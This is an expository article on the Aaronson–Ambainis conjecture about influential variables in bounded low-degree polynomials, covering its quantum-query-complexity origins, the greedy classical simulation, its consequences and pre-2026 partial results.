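# The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture: its history from 2008 to the proof of 2026

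## What does the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture say?

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, now a theorem, concerns low-degree polynomials whose variables take only the values 0 and 1 and whose own values stay between 0 and 1. Unless such a polynomial is nearly constant, at least one of its variables has a noticeable effect on its value, and the guaranteed size of that effect does not shrink as the number of variables grows. The conjecture belongs to the analysis of Boolean functions, the branch of mathematics that studies functions of strings of bits. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis, two theorists of quantum computing, proposed it in *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups* (2009) while studying which problems quantum computers can solve much faster than ordinary ones.

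### Bits, queries and oracles

The inputs are strings of n bits, and the set of all 2ⁿ such strings is written {0,1}ⁿ. An algorithm has to answer a yes-or-no question about an input string x, such as whether it contains more 1s than 0s. In the query model, the algorithm starts with no information about x and gets it only through queries, each of which counts as one unit. A classical query specifies a position i and returns the bit xᵢ.

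Query complexity counts only queries and ignores all other computation. As Hamoudi (2025) points out in *A Brief Introduction to Quantum Query Complexity*, a problem can therefore need few queries and still take a long time to solve, but for most problems of interest the number of queries is a good proxy for the real difficulty. Similarly, according to the lecture notes *Quantum Computing* (2019), the total running time of a quantum algorithm is in many cases not much larger than its query count. Counting only queries lets researchers prove outright that certain problems need many of them, while they can rarely prove that a problem needs a long running time.

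A deterministic classical algorithm in this model is a decision tree. It reads one bit at the root, moves to the left or right branch depending on the bit's value, reads another bit there, and so on until it reaches a leaf labelled with the output. The depth of the tree is the largest number of bits it reads on any input. For example, the majority function on three bits outputs the value that occurs more often. A tree for it can read the first two bits and, if they agree, output their shared value. If they differ, it reads the third bit and outputs that. This tree has depth 3, although it reads only two bits on half of all inputs. A randomized algorithm picks a decision tree at random, so on a given input it answers "yes" with some probability.

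A quantum computer can hold a superposition, which is a weighted combination of many states. If it holds a superposition of the positions 1 to n, a single quantum query attaches the bit xᵢ to every position i. Measuring the result yields only one position and its bit, so the query does not reveal the whole string. But the algorithm can process the superposition between queries, so that the weights reinforce or cancel each other, and measure only at the end. Like a randomized algorithm, it then answers "yes" with a probability that depends on the input.

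An oracle, or black box, is an input that an algorithm can reach only through queries. *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* (2025) compares it to the Oracle at Delphi, who answers specific questions but does not volunteer everything she knows. A random oracle is a very long string in which an independent fair coin toss decides each bit. Complexity theorists use random oracles to compare classes of problems when the input almost certainly has no pattern to exploit. This is one reason the conjecture concerns averages over all inputs rather than the worst case.

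### Polynomials on bits

Every function on {0,1}ⁿ is a polynomial in the bits. To see this, fix an input a and multiply together one factor for each position: xᵢ where a has a 1, and 1 − xᵢ where a has a 0. The product equals 1 at a and 0 at every other input. Multiply it by the function's value at a, add up the results for all a, and the sum agrees with the function everywhere. Since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, no variable needs a power higher than the first, so the polynomial is multilinear. O'Donnell (2021), in his textbook on the analysis of Boolean functions, proves that each function has exactly one multilinear expression. For the majority of three bits it is

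x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃.

The degree d is the largest number of variables multiplied together in one term, here 3. A decision tree of depth D, which makes at most D queries, corresponds to a polynomial of degree at most D, because each path to a "yes" leaf contributes a product of at most D factors. Averaging over coin tosses does not raise the degree, so the probability that a randomized algorithm with at most D queries answers "yes" is also a polynomial of degree at most D.

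A bounded polynomial takes values between 0 and 1 on all 0/1 inputs. Some, such as majority, are Boolean-valued, meaning they take only the values 0 and 1. Others also take values in between, as an algorithm's acceptance probability (its chance of answering "yes") usually does. The conjecture covers both kinds, and polynomials of the second kind made it hard to prove.

### Variance and influence

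Two numbers measure how a polynomial p behaves on a uniformly random input x, where E stands for the average over all 2ⁿ inputs. The variance,

Var(p) = E[(p(x) − E[p])²],

measures how far p is from being constant. It is 0 for a constant and at most 1/4 for a bounded polynomial. For a Boolean-valued one it equals the probability of the value 1 times the probability of the value 0.

The influence of the i-th variable measures how much that variable matters on its own. Write x⁽ⁱ⁾ for the input x with its i-th bit flipped. Then

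Infᵢ(p) = E[(p(x) − p(x⁽ⁱ⁾))²].

The influence of a variable is the average, over all inputs, of the squared change in p when that variable's bit is flipped. If p is Boolean-valued, the change has size 0 or 1, so the influence is the probability that the flip changes the answer. The total influence is the sum of the influences of all n variables. Aaronson and Ambainis use this definition, as does *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), an exposition of the proof. Some other papers let the values run from −1 to 1 and put a factor of 1/2 inside the square, which changes only constants.

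A small example comes from Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the announcement by the company (PSI for short) whose research system found the proof. It has four bits and degree 2:

p(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃.

PSI's illustration is a dial wired to four switches. The dial reads 0.1 with every switch off and 0.9 with every switch on. Switch 4 alone moves the needle by 0.5, while switch 1 does nothing unless switch 2 is on.

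| Bit | Size of the change when it flips | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 if x₂ = 1, otherwise 0 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.2 if x₁ = 1, otherwise 0 | 0.02 |
| 3 | always 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | always 0.5 | 0.25 |

The total influence is 0.30. The three non-constant terms share no variables, so their variances add up. The term 0.5x₄ contributes 0.0625, 0.1x₃ contributes 0.0025, and 0.2x₁x₂, which is non-zero on a quarter of the inputs, contributes 0.0075. The variance is therefore 0.0725, most of it due to bit 4.

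The Fourier expansion puts all these quantities into one framework. Replace each bit by a sign, yᵢ = 1 − 2xᵢ, so that 0 becomes +1 and 1 becomes −1, and multiply out. The four-bit example turns into

0.45 − 0.05y₁ − 0.05y₂ − 0.05y₃ − 0.25y₄ + 0.05y₁y₂.

The degree has not changed, but products of signs have a property that products of bits lack: two different products, multiplied together, average to 0 over all inputs. Squares therefore add up without cross terms. If c(S) is the coefficient of the product of the signs in a set S, then

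- the mean of p is the constant coefficient, here 0.45;
- Var(p) is the sum of c(S)² over all non-empty sets S;
- Infᵢ(p) is 4 times the sum of c(S)² over the sets S that contain i;
- the total influence is 4 times the sum of |S|·c(S)², where |S| is the number of variables in S.

In the example, 0.25² plus four times 0.05² gives 0.0725 again.

Each non-empty set S has between 1 and d variables, so by the last formula the total influence is between 4·Var(p) and 4d·Var(p). Since the variance of a bounded polynomial is at most 1/4, the total influence is at most d, a bound that Aaronson and Ambainis call folklore and prove in much this way. A bounded polynomial of low degree therefore cannot have many highly influential variables. For example, at most 10d variables can have influence 0.1 or more. The bound does not settle whether such a polynomial must have any highly influential variables.

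### The exact statement

Let p be a polynomial of degree d in n variables with 0 ≤ p(x) ≤ 1 for every x in {0,1}ⁿ, and suppose that Var(p) ≥ ε for some ε > 0. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that there is then a variable i with

Infᵢ(p) ≥ (ε/d)^O(1).

The O(1) in the exponent stands for a single constant that works for all polynomials, whatever their degree or number of variables. The conjecture does not specify its value, which could be 2 or 100. The bound must be a fixed power of ε/d, so doubling the degree shrinks it by at most a constant factor. A bound such as ε/2^d would be too weak, because it halves each time the degree increases by one.

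The conjecture's lower bound on influence does not depend on n, the number of variables. If the bound could shrink in proportion to 1/n, there would be nothing to prove, because the total influence is at least 4ε and so at least one variable must have influence at least 4ε/n. For the four-bit example this gives 0.0725, which is a useful guarantee. For a polynomial in 2¹⁰⁰ variables, a normal input length when the string is an oracle, it is too small to be useful. The conjecture gives the same bound for 2¹⁰⁰ variables as for four, provided that the degree and the variance are the same.

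The conjecture also needs the boundedness hypothesis. For bits x₁, …, xₙ, the polynomial (x₁ + … + xₙ − n/2)/√n + 1/2 has degree 1 and variance 1/4, yet each variable has influence only 1/n. It satisfies every hypothesis except boundedness, since its value when all bits equal 1 is 1/2 + √n/2, which is far above 1 for large n. Cutting off the values outside the interval from 0 to 1 would make it bounded, but the result would no longer have low degree. A proof of the conjecture therefore has to use low degree and boundedness together, and the Fourier formulas above are poorly suited to this. They express variance and influence simply in terms of the coefficients, but no comparably simple condition on the coefficients determines whether all 2ⁿ values lie between 0 and 1.

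For degree 1, the two conditions combine easily. *A Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture* (Turturean, 2026), the paper behind PSI's announcement, includes the short argument. Write p as a constant plus a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ. The difference between its largest and smallest values is |a₁| + … + |aₙ|, which is at most 1 because p is bounded. Flipping bit i changes the value by aᵢ, so the influence of that bit is aᵢ². The variance is a quarter of the sum of the squares aᵢ², and because the absolute values add up to at most 1, that sum is at most the largest |aᵢ|. The largest influence is therefore at least 16·Var(p)². From degree 2 onwards, the terms interact, as x₁ and x₂ do in the dial example, and the extreme values of p no longer have such a simple formula.

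### Why the bound depends on both variance and degree

No positive lower bound on the largest influence can depend on the degree alone. The average of n bits, (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n, is bounded and has degree 1, the lowest possible for a non-constant polynomial, but flipping a bit changes it by only 1/n. Every influence is therefore 1/n², which is 0.0001 for a hundred bits and approaches 0 as n grows. The variance is 1/(4n), which also approaches 0, because the average of many random bits is nearly always close to 1/2. In this example the largest influence equals 16·Var(p)² exactly, so the degree-1 bound is the best possible, and no version of the conjecture can hold with an exponent below 2 on the variance.

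High variance alone does not guarantee an influential variable either. The majority function on an odd number n of bits is 1 on exactly half of the inputs, so its variance is 1/4, the largest value a bounded polynomial can have. A single bit changes the outcome only when the other n − 1 bits split evenly, which becomes rare as n grows. All the influences are equal by symmetry, and a direct calculation, outlined in lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, shows that they are of order 1/√n. For n = 10,001, each is about 0.008. Majority is not a counterexample to the conjecture, because it has high degree. *Central Limit Theorem and Majority* (Bun, 2022) gives its total influence as about √(2/π)·√n, or 0.8√n. The total influence of a bounded polynomial never exceeds its degree, so the degree of majority must be at least about 0.8√n, and it is in fact n, the maximum. Each bit's influence, about 0.8/√n,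 is therefore well above ε/d = 1/(4n).

Aaronson and Ambainis posed the conjecture because of its connection to quantum computing. The acceptance probability of a quantum algorithm that makes few queries is a bounded polynomial of low degree, and a classical algorithm can use an influential variable to choose which bit to read next. PSI announced the proof on 6 November 2026. Four days later, Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026) gave a shorter proof in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*, building on a central inequality from PSI's proof.

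## Where did the conjecture come from, and why did it matter for quantum computing?

The conjecture grew out of a question about complexity classes that Lance Fortnow and John Rogers raised in 1998. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input length. For BPP, the computer may also toss coins and give a wrong answer with probability at most 1/3 on each input. BQP is defined like BPP, but for a quantum computer. BQP contains BPP, and most researchers expect it to be larger. Proving that it is larger would also separate BPP from PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, which nobody knew how to do.

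Theorists therefore compare the classes relative to an oracle that both kinds of computer may query. In the early 1990s Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani constructed an oracle relative to which BQP is larger than BPP, but they designed it to suit a quantum algorithm. Fortnow and Rogers, in *Complexity Limitations on Quantum Computation*, considered a random oracle instead, motivated by cryptography. Daniel Simon had asked whether the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, would imply that quantum computers are more powerful than classical ones. Fortnow and Rogers constructed an oracle relative to which one-way functions exist and yet P = BQP. However, their functions were hard to invert only in the worst case, while cryptography needs functions that are hard to invert on a large fraction of inputs. Such functions exist relative to a random oracle, so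 a proof that P = BQP relative to a random oracle would have covered the cryptographic case.

They also showed why nobody should expect to prove this without extra assumptions. If P = BQP relative to a random oracle, then BQP = BPP with no oracle, so an ordinary computer with access to coin tosses could factor large numbers efficiently. They suggested proving the equality under a strong assumption such as P = PSPACE, which would leave the number of queries as the only obstacle.

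Scott Aaronson began working on the problem around 1999. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, he recalls looking for either a separation or a general method of classical simulation that would work for most values of the oracle string, and finding neither. He raised the question again in his 2005 list of open problems, *Ten Semi-Grand Challenges for Quantum Computing Theory*. Under the heading "Beyond Shor and Grover", he asked for a fast quantum query algorithm that has no fast classical simulation even on most oracle strings. Shor's and Simon's algorithms, the best-known exponential speedups, do not qualify because they work only on very unusual strings.

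### What "structure" means

In Simon's problem, the input is a function f from n-bit strings to n-bit strings. Each value of f occurs for exactly two inputs, x and x ⊕ s, where s is a hidden non-zero string and x ⊕ s is x with the bits flipped wherever s has a 1. The algorithm must find s by querying values of f. A classical algorithm essentially has to find two inputs with the same value by luck, which takes about 2^(n/2) queries. A quantum algorithm queries all inputs in superposition and measures the value, which leaves a superposition of two inputs, x and x ⊕ s. After a Fourier transform, the outcomes that do not cancel each give one linear equation for the bits of s. About n repetitions are enough to solve for s.

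All the repetitions give equations for the same s, so the equations can be combined. In a random function, pairs of inputs that share a value have no common difference, so the equations could not be combined. Shor's factoring algorithm exploits a similar regularity. Its core problem is to find the period of a very long list of integers that is promised to repeat after some fixed number of steps.

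Very few inputs satisfy promises of this kind. For n = 3, there are 8⁸ (about 16.8 million) functions from 3-bit strings to 3-bit strings, and only 11,760 of them, or about one in 1,400, satisfy Simon's promise. For n = 4, the fraction is about one in 2.4 billion.

Without the hidden regularity, the large speedups disappear in the cases that researchers understood. Grover's algorithm searches an arbitrary string of N bits for a 1 using about √N queries, while a classical algorithm needs about N. No quantum algorithm can do better than Grover's. If Simon's promise is weakened so that f only has to be one-to-one or two-to-one, with no hidden s, telling the two cases apart also allows only a polynomial speedup.

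In 1998, Beals, Buhrman, Cleve, Mosca and de Wolf proved that if a quantum algorithm computes a total Boolean function, one with a correct answer on every input string, with T queries, then a decision tree computes it with O(T⁶). Aaronson and Ambainis summarise the proof as a chain of three inequalities. The block sensitivity b of a function is the largest number of non-overlapping blocks of bits, at any one input, such that flipping any single block changes the answer. A quantum algorithm has to detect every such flip, which takes at least about √b queries, so b is O(T²). Block sensitivity also limits the size of certificates, sets of bits whose values fix the answer, to O(b²), and the depth of the best decision tree to O(b³), which is O(T⁶).

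This argument fails for a function with a promise, because flipping a block may produce a string that violates the promise, and on such a string the algorithm may output anything. It was already known that a promise satisfied by almost no string can permit an exponential speedup, and that only a polynomial speedup is possible without a promise. The open case was a mild promise, which a constant fraction of all strings satisfy.

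### The simulation conjecture

An exponential quantum speedup is possible even under a mild promise, one that nearly every input satisfies. Aaronson and Ambainis give an example based on work by Buhrman, Fortnow, Newman and Röhrig. They encode the inputs to Simon's problem as strings of N bits. The answer is 1 on every string that satisfies Simon's promise, and 0 on every string that differs from all of those in at least a tenth of its positions. Strings in between are excluded. Nearly every string satisfies this new promise, because nearly every string is far from all those that satisfy Simon's. A quantum algorithm solves the problem with O(log N) queries, while a randomized classical algorithm needs at least about √(N/log N).

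But an algorithm that makes no queries and always outputs 0 is also right on nearly every string. The quantum advantage exists only on the rare strings with the answer 1. Aaronson and Ambainis therefore asked for a classical algorithm that succeeds on most inputs instead of all of them, which gives the simulation conjecture:

Suppose a quantum algorithm makes T queries to a string of bits. For any positive ε and δ, some deterministic classical algorithm estimates the quantum algorithm's acceptance probability to within ε on all but a fraction δ of the inputs. The classical algorithm's query count is at most a fixed polynomial in T, 1/ε and 1/δ.

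Aaronson and Ambainis proved that this statement, which involves no promise, is equivalent to one about problems with a promise. Suppose that at least a fraction c of all strings satisfy the promise of a yes-or-no problem, and that a quantum algorithm solves the problem with T queries. In the equivalent form, a classical algorithm solves it on all but a fraction α of the strings that satisfy the promise, with a number of queries polynomial in T, 1/α and 1/c.

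In one direction of the equivalence, a quantum algorithm that solves the problem accepts with probability at least 2/3 or at most 1/3, so an estimate accurate to within 1/7 distinguishes the two cases. Setting δ = αc keeps the failures below a fraction α of the allowed strings, even if every failure is on an allowed string. The proof of the other direction divides the interval from 0 to 1 into k equal steps. For each step, the problem is to decide whether the acceptance probability lies below or above the step, under the promise that it does not lie inside. A quantum algorithm solves each problem with O(kT) queries, and all but at most one of the promises hold for at least a quarter of all strings. Running the classical algorithms for these problems one after another then locates the acceptance probability to within a few steps.

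Aaronson and Ambainis, who had known of the simulation conjecture since about 1999, call it "folklore", meaning that it circulated among researchers without a known author. Blanc and colleagues trace its first written appearances to Aaronson's 2005 list and 2008 lecture.

### The classical precedent

A similar theorem was already known for ordinary computers, with certificates in place of quantum algorithms. In the majority function on three bits, for example, any two bits that agree form a certificate because they determine the output. If every input of a total Boolean function has a certificate of at most C bits, then a decision tree of depth at most C² computes the function. Gábor Tardos conjectured that if all but a small fraction of the inputs have short certificates, then a shallow decision tree is right on most inputs. Clifford Smyth proved this in 2002.

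Smyth's theorem gives a decision tree of depth O(C²/ε³) that errs on at most a fraction ε of the inputs, where C is roughly the certificate size that suffices on all but a fraction ε³/30 of them. For a tree that is right on 90% of inputs, short certificates must therefore exist for all but about one input in 30,000.

His proof uses Reimer's inequality, a result in probability about events that occur for separate reasons. Let A and B be two events that depend on a string of independent random bits. They occur disjointly if the values of one set of bits guarantee A and the values of another set, with no bit in common, guarantee B. By Reimer's inequality, the probability that A and B occur disjointly is at most the probability of A times the probability of B. For example, given two fair bits, let A and B both be the event that at least one bit is 1, which has probability 3/4. They occur disjointly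 only when both bits are 1, which has probability 1/4, below the bound of 9/16. The inequality is relevant to Tardos's problem because the sets of bits in the definition are certificates for the two events.

NP ∩ coNP is the class of problems for which every answer, yes or no, has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Relative to an oracle, checking such a proof involves only a few oracle bits, which form a certificate. Using earlier work by Jeff Kahn, Michael Saks and Smyth, Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich showed that if P = NP, then relative to a random oracle an ordinary algorithm solves every problem in NP ∩ coNP on most inputs, at least for infinitely many input lengths. Proving the opposite would therefore require proving P ≠ NP. Aaronson and Ambainis wanted the same kind of result for BQP, but the acceptance probability of a quantum algorithm does not come with short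 certificates, so they used polynomials instead.

### From a lecture in 2008 to a paper in 2014

Around 2008 Aaronson noticed that the simulation conjecture would follow from a statement about influences in low-degree polynomials. He presented the idea that year in a lecture at Banff. *Quantum Speedups Require Structure or Depth* (2026) gives the lecture's title as "How to solve longstanding open problems in quantum computing using only Fourier Analysis". At about the same time, Andris Ambainis made progress on a different problem that Aaronson had told him about, concerning functions that are symmetric under permutations. They published the two lines of work together as *The Need for Structure in Quantum Speedups*, which appeared online in November 2009, at the conference Innovations in Computer Science in 2011, and in the journal *Theory of Computing* in August 2014.

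Sources differ on the conjecture's date because some count from the lecture and others from the paper. Turturean traces it to the 2008 lecture. *Quantum speedups need structure* (2019), a preprint that Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein later withdrew, also gives 2008. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he and Ambainis posed it in 2009. A date of 1999 refers to the simulation conjecture.

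The first version of the paper defined influence as the average size of the change, E|p(x) − p(x⁽ⁱ⁾)|, without squaring it. Artūrs Bačkurs later found an error in the argument that connected this version to quantum algorithms, and Aaronson and Ambainis repaired it by squaring the change. Since no change exceeds 1, the new influence is at most the old one and at least its square. This difference does not alter the substance of the conjecture, which allows any fixed power. Bačkurs and Mohammad Bavarian then repaired the original argument too, by showing that the unsquared influences of a bounded polynomial of degree d add up to O(d³ log d).

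Aaronson and Ambainis introduced the conjecture as a secondary part of their paper, in the "more exploratory" half that followed their theorem on symmetric functions. According to Aaronson, the reviewers objected that this half merely reduced one unsolved problem to another. An advantage of the new problem was that it could be stated without quantum computing. Specialists in Boolean functions, including Ryan O'Donnell and Guy Kindler, tried to solve it, and Terence Tao spent an hour or two on it when Aaronson visited UCLA.

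### How an influential variable leads to a simulation

The reduction starts from a lemma that Beals and his co-authors proved in their 1998 paper: if a quantum algorithm makes T queries, its acceptance probability is a bounded polynomial of degree at most 2T in the input bits.

To see why, write the algorithm's state as a superposition of triples (i, b, z), where i is a position in the input, b is a bit that receives the answer and z is the rest of the memory. Each triple has a weight, called its amplitude, which may be negative or complex. Before the first query the amplitudes do not depend on the input, so they are polynomials of degree 0. A query flips b whenever xᵢ = 1. The new amplitude of (i, b, z) is therefore

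(1 − xᵢ) · (old amplitude of (i, b, z)) + xᵢ · (old amplitude of (i, 1 − b, z)),

and its degree is at most one higher than before. Between queries the algorithm replaces the amplitudes by fixed linear combinations of one another, which does not raise the degree. After T queries, each amplitude has degree at most T. The acceptance probability is the sum of the squared sizes of the amplitudes of all accepting states, so its degree is at most 2T. It lies between 0 and 1 on every input because it is a probability.

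The factor of 2 is necessary. A quantum algorithm can determine with one query whether two bits differ, and the corresponding polynomial, x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, has degree 2. The polynomial for a classical algorithm with one query has degree at most 1.

Given the polynomial p, the classical simulation of Aaronson and Ambainis is a greedy algorithm:

1. Compute the variance of the current polynomial. If it is at most ε²δ/2, output the polynomial's mean and stop.
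2. Otherwise, query the variable with the largest influence.
3. Substitute the answer for that variable, which leaves a polynomial in one variable fewer, and return to step 1.

Only step 2 queries the input. The quantum algorithm is known, so p is known too, and the simulation can compute variances and influences without querying it. Fixing a variable keeps the polynomial bounded and does not raise its degree, so the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture applies in every round.

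The stopping rule makes the output accurate. By Chebyshev's inequality, a polynomial with variance v differs from its mean by more than ε on at most a fraction v/ε² of its inputs, which is at most δ/2 when v ≤ ε²δ/2.

The number of queries depends on the total influence, which is at most 2T at the start. When the algorithm queries variable i, the bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The influence of each other variable stays the same on average, because it was already an average over inputs with xᵢ = 0 and inputs with xᵢ = 1. The influence of variable i drops to zero, so the total influence falls on average by exactly the influence of variable i.

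If each queried variable has influence at least w, the expected number of queries is at most 2T/w, because the total influence cannot become negative. By Markov's inequality, the algorithm stops within 4T/(δw) queries on all but a fraction δ/2 of the inputs. The simulation can cut off any longer run, and it then fails on at most a fraction δ of the inputs, including those where its output is inaccurate.

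For the four-switch dial with p(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃, the total influence is 0.30, of which bit 4 contributes 0.25. The algorithm queries bit 4 first, which lowers the total influence to 0.05 and the variance from 0.0725 to 0.01. If x₄ = 1, the mean is now 0.7, which is within 0.1 of the true value on seven eighths of the remaining inputs. If the algorithm then queries bit 1, the total influence falls to 0.01 when x₁ = 0 but stays at 0.05 when x₁ = 1, because bit 2 then has more influence. The average is 0.03, lower by exactly the 0.02 that bit 1 contributed. The fall is guaranteed only on average, so the proof bounds the number of queries for most inputs, not all.

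### How many queries the simulation needs

Aaronson and Ambainis could say only that the number of queries was polynomial, since their conjecture left the exponent open. Turturean's proof gives a variable of influence at least (ε/d)⁷ whenever the variance is at least ε. In the simulation, the degree is at most 2T and the variance exceeds ε²δ/2 until the algorithm stops, so w can be (ε²δ/(4T))⁷. Then 4T/(δw) becomes

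(4T)⁸ ε⁻¹⁴ δ⁻⁸.

For a quantum algorithm with T = 10 queries and an estimate within 0.1 on 90% of inputs, the bound is 40⁸ × 10¹⁴ × 10⁸, or about 6.6 × 10³⁴ classical queries. A string of 2¹⁰⁰ bits has only about 1.3 × 10³⁰ bits, so reading all of them would take fewer queries than the bound allows. The bound is informative only for strings longer than about 2¹¹⁵ bits.

Part of this number comes from rounding. In a sharper form of Turturean's theorem, the largest influence is at least about 0.0025 · Var(p)^(5/2)/d⁶. The same argument then gives about 1.8 × 10²¹ queries, which is still far too many to make in practice. Both figures are upper bounds, and the greedy algorithm may stop much earlier on a particular polynomial.

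A polynomial bound does limit growth. Doubling T multiplies the first bound by 256, however long the string is. An exponential speedup on most inputs would eventually exceed any such bound.

### Three consequences

Aaronson and Ambainis derived three consequences from their conjecture, and all three now hold. The first is the simulation conjecture itself.

The second concerns total Boolean functions and algorithms that may fail on some inputs. Let D_ε(f) be the smallest number of queries with which a deterministic classical algorithm computes f correctly on at least a fraction 1 − ε of the inputs, and let Q_ε(f) be the corresponding number for quantum algorithms. Then

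D_{ε+δ}(f) ≤ (Q_ε(f)/δ)^O(1)

for all positive ε and δ. To prove this, run the greedy simulation with accuracy 1/10 and answer 1 if the estimate is at least 1/2. The classical algorithm may fail on an additional fraction δ of the inputs, where the simulation itself fails. The theorem of Beals and his co-authors had covered only algorithms that succeed on every input. The new inequality is also tighter than Smyth's in one respect, since δ can be as small as one likes while Smyth's theorem requires certificates for a much larger share of the inputs than the tree gets right.

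The third consequence, which returns to Fortnow and Rogers, is that if P = P^#P, then relative to a random oracle every problem in BQP is in AvgP, with probability 1 over the choice of oracle. Here P^#P consists of the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time if it can get immediate answers to counting questions, such as how many solutions a given puzzle has. AvgP, as Aaronson and Ambainis use the name, consists of the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm solves on all but a vanishing fraction of the inputs of each length. (Blanc and colleagues call this class HeurP, because other authors reserve AvgP for algorithms that never give a wrong answer.)

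The assumption P = P^#P is needed because the simulation conjecture limits the number of queries but not the computing time. The relevant part of the oracle is exponentially long, so the polynomial can have exponentially many terms. Its mean, variance and influences are sums that a computer could evaluate quickly if counting were easy, so under the assumption the greedy algorithm runs in polynomial time. Aaronson and Ambainis set its failure probability over random oracles at 1/n³ for inputs of length n. The probability that it fails on more than a fraction 1/n of those inputs is then below 1/n². Since the sum of 1/n² over all n is finite, this almost surely happens for only finitely many lengths, and the algorithm can store the answers for those.

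The result is also a barrier to proving that BQP is not contained in AvgP relative to a random oracle, because any such proof would also show that P ≠ P^#P and so settle a long-standing open question about ordinary computation. Blanc and colleagues reached a stronger conclusion of the same kind in 2026.

Aaronson considers this an answer to Fortnow and Rogers, because it explains why nobody had managed to prove a separation. Blanc and colleagues describe the original question as still open. Taken literally, it is, because BQP and P require correctness on every input and the simulation allows errors on a few. The barrier therefore does not rule out a proof that, relative to a random oracle, quantum computers have an advantage on a vanishing fraction of inputs. Aaronson and Ambainis noted that a much stronger conjecture, with an exponentially small failure rate in place of 1/n³, would remove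 this exception and give P = BQP relative to a random oracle whenever P = P^#P.

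## Why did the first bounds shrink exponentially with the degree?

When Aaronson and Ambainis stated the conjecture, it was already known for polynomials that take only the values 0 and 1. O'Donnell, Saks and colleagues (2005) had proved in *Every decision tree has an influential variable* that a Boolean-valued function with a shallow decision tree has a variable of large influence, and older results showed that every Boolean-valued function of low degree has a shallow decision tree. For polynomials that can take any values between 0 and 1, the general bounds known before 2026 shrank by at least a constant factor each time the degree rose by one.

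### Polynomials with only two values

The first bound in the Boolean-valued case was also exponentially small. A decision tree of depth D can involve almost 2^D variables, since different paths may read different bits. Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved in 1988 that a function of m variables that is 0 and 1 about equally often has a variable of influence at least of order (log m)/m. Setting m = 2^D gives a bound of order D/2^D, which was the best in terms of depth until 2005.

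O'Donnell and colleagues raised it to 1/D by taking into account how often the tree reads each variable. Let f be Boolean-valued, take any decision tree that computes it, and let δᵢ be the probability that the tree reads bit i of a random input. The OSSS inequality, named after the four authors' initials, is

4 · Pr[f = 1] · Pr[f = 0] ≤ δ₁·Inf₁(f) + … + δₙ·Infₙ(f).

The δᵢ add up to the average number of bits the tree reads, which is at most its depth. So some variable has influence at least 4 · Pr[f = 1] · Pr[f = 0] / D(f), where D(f) is the smallest depth of a tree that computes f.

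The proof compares two independent random inputs x and y. It runs the tree on x and forms a hybrid input with the bits of x at the positions the tree read and the bits of y everywhere else. The tree takes the same path on the hybrid as on x, so f has the same value on both. The proof then replaces the bits of x in the hybrid with those of y, one at a time and in the order the tree read them, until the hybrid equals y. If f(x) and f(y) differ, which happens with probability 2 · Pr[f = 1] · Pr[f = 0], at least one replacement changed the value of f.

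When the tree is about to read bit i, every bit it has already read has been replaced in the hybrid. The hybrid is therefore still a uniformly random input, and replacing bit i amounts to tossing a new coin for it. The new bit equals the old one half the time, so the value of f changes with probability Infᵢ(f)/2. Multiplying this by the probability δᵢ that the tree reads bit i and summing over all bits gives the inequality.

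For example, the selection function on three bits outputs x₂ if x₁ = 1 and x₃ if x₁ = 0. The tree reads x₁ and then the bit it selects, so the δᵢ are 1, 1/2 and 1/2. Each variable has influence 1/2, because flipping x₁ changes the output when x₂ and x₃ differ, and flipping x₂ or x₃ changes it when x₁ selects that bit. The right-hand side is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 1, and the left-hand side is also 1 because the two outputs are equally likely. For the majority of three bits, the δᵢ are 1, 1 and 1/2, every influence is 1/2, and the right-hand side is 5/4. The inequality is strict here because two replacements can cancel each other.

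### From degree to depth

Applying this to polynomials requires a bound on depth in terms of degree. Noam Nisan and Mario Szegedy showed in 1992 that depth is at most polynomial in the degree. A short version of the argument bounds the block sensitivity b. If we start from an input x with b sensitive blocks and flip each block independently with probability t, the average value of f is a polynomial in t of degree at most d, and it stays between 0 and 1 for all t from 0 to 1. Its slope at t = 0 is the sum of the changes caused by flipping each block alone. Since f has only two values, these changes all have size 1 and the same sign, so the slope has size b. By an inequality of Andrey Markov, a polynomial of degree d that stays between 0 and 1 on this interval has slope at most d² in size, so b is at most d².

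Beals and his co-authors used a chain of inequalities that bounds decision-tree depth by O(b³), and therefore by O(d⁶). O'Donnell and colleagues cite a sharper bound of O(d⁴) by Nisan and Roman Smolensky, and *Quantum speedups need structure* cites one of order d³ by Gatis Midrijānis. A Boolean-valued polynomial of degree d therefore has a variable with influence at least of order Var(f)/d³. This is much larger than the lower bound of 2^(−d) that Nisan and Szegedy had proved for every variable on which f depends.

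The same method covers any Boolean-valued function f that a polynomial of degree d approximates to within 1/3 on every input. Such a function has depth O(d⁶), and one of its variables has influence at least of order Var(f)/d⁶. The result applies to every quantum algorithm that answers a yes-or-no question with bounded error on all inputs.

### Where this argument stops

Aaronson and Ambainis point out that the acceptance probability of a quantum algorithm need not approximate any total Boolean function. This is true even for a classical algorithm that reads one of n bits at random and accepts if the bit is 1. Its acceptance probability is the average of the bits, which for large n is close to 1/2 on nearly every input, far from both 0 and 1.

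Rounding the polynomial to 0 or 1 does not help. The average of n bits has degree 1, but rounding it at 1/2 gives the majority function, which has degree n when n is odd. So the rounded function may have no shallow decision tree, and its influences may differ greatly from those of the original polynomial.

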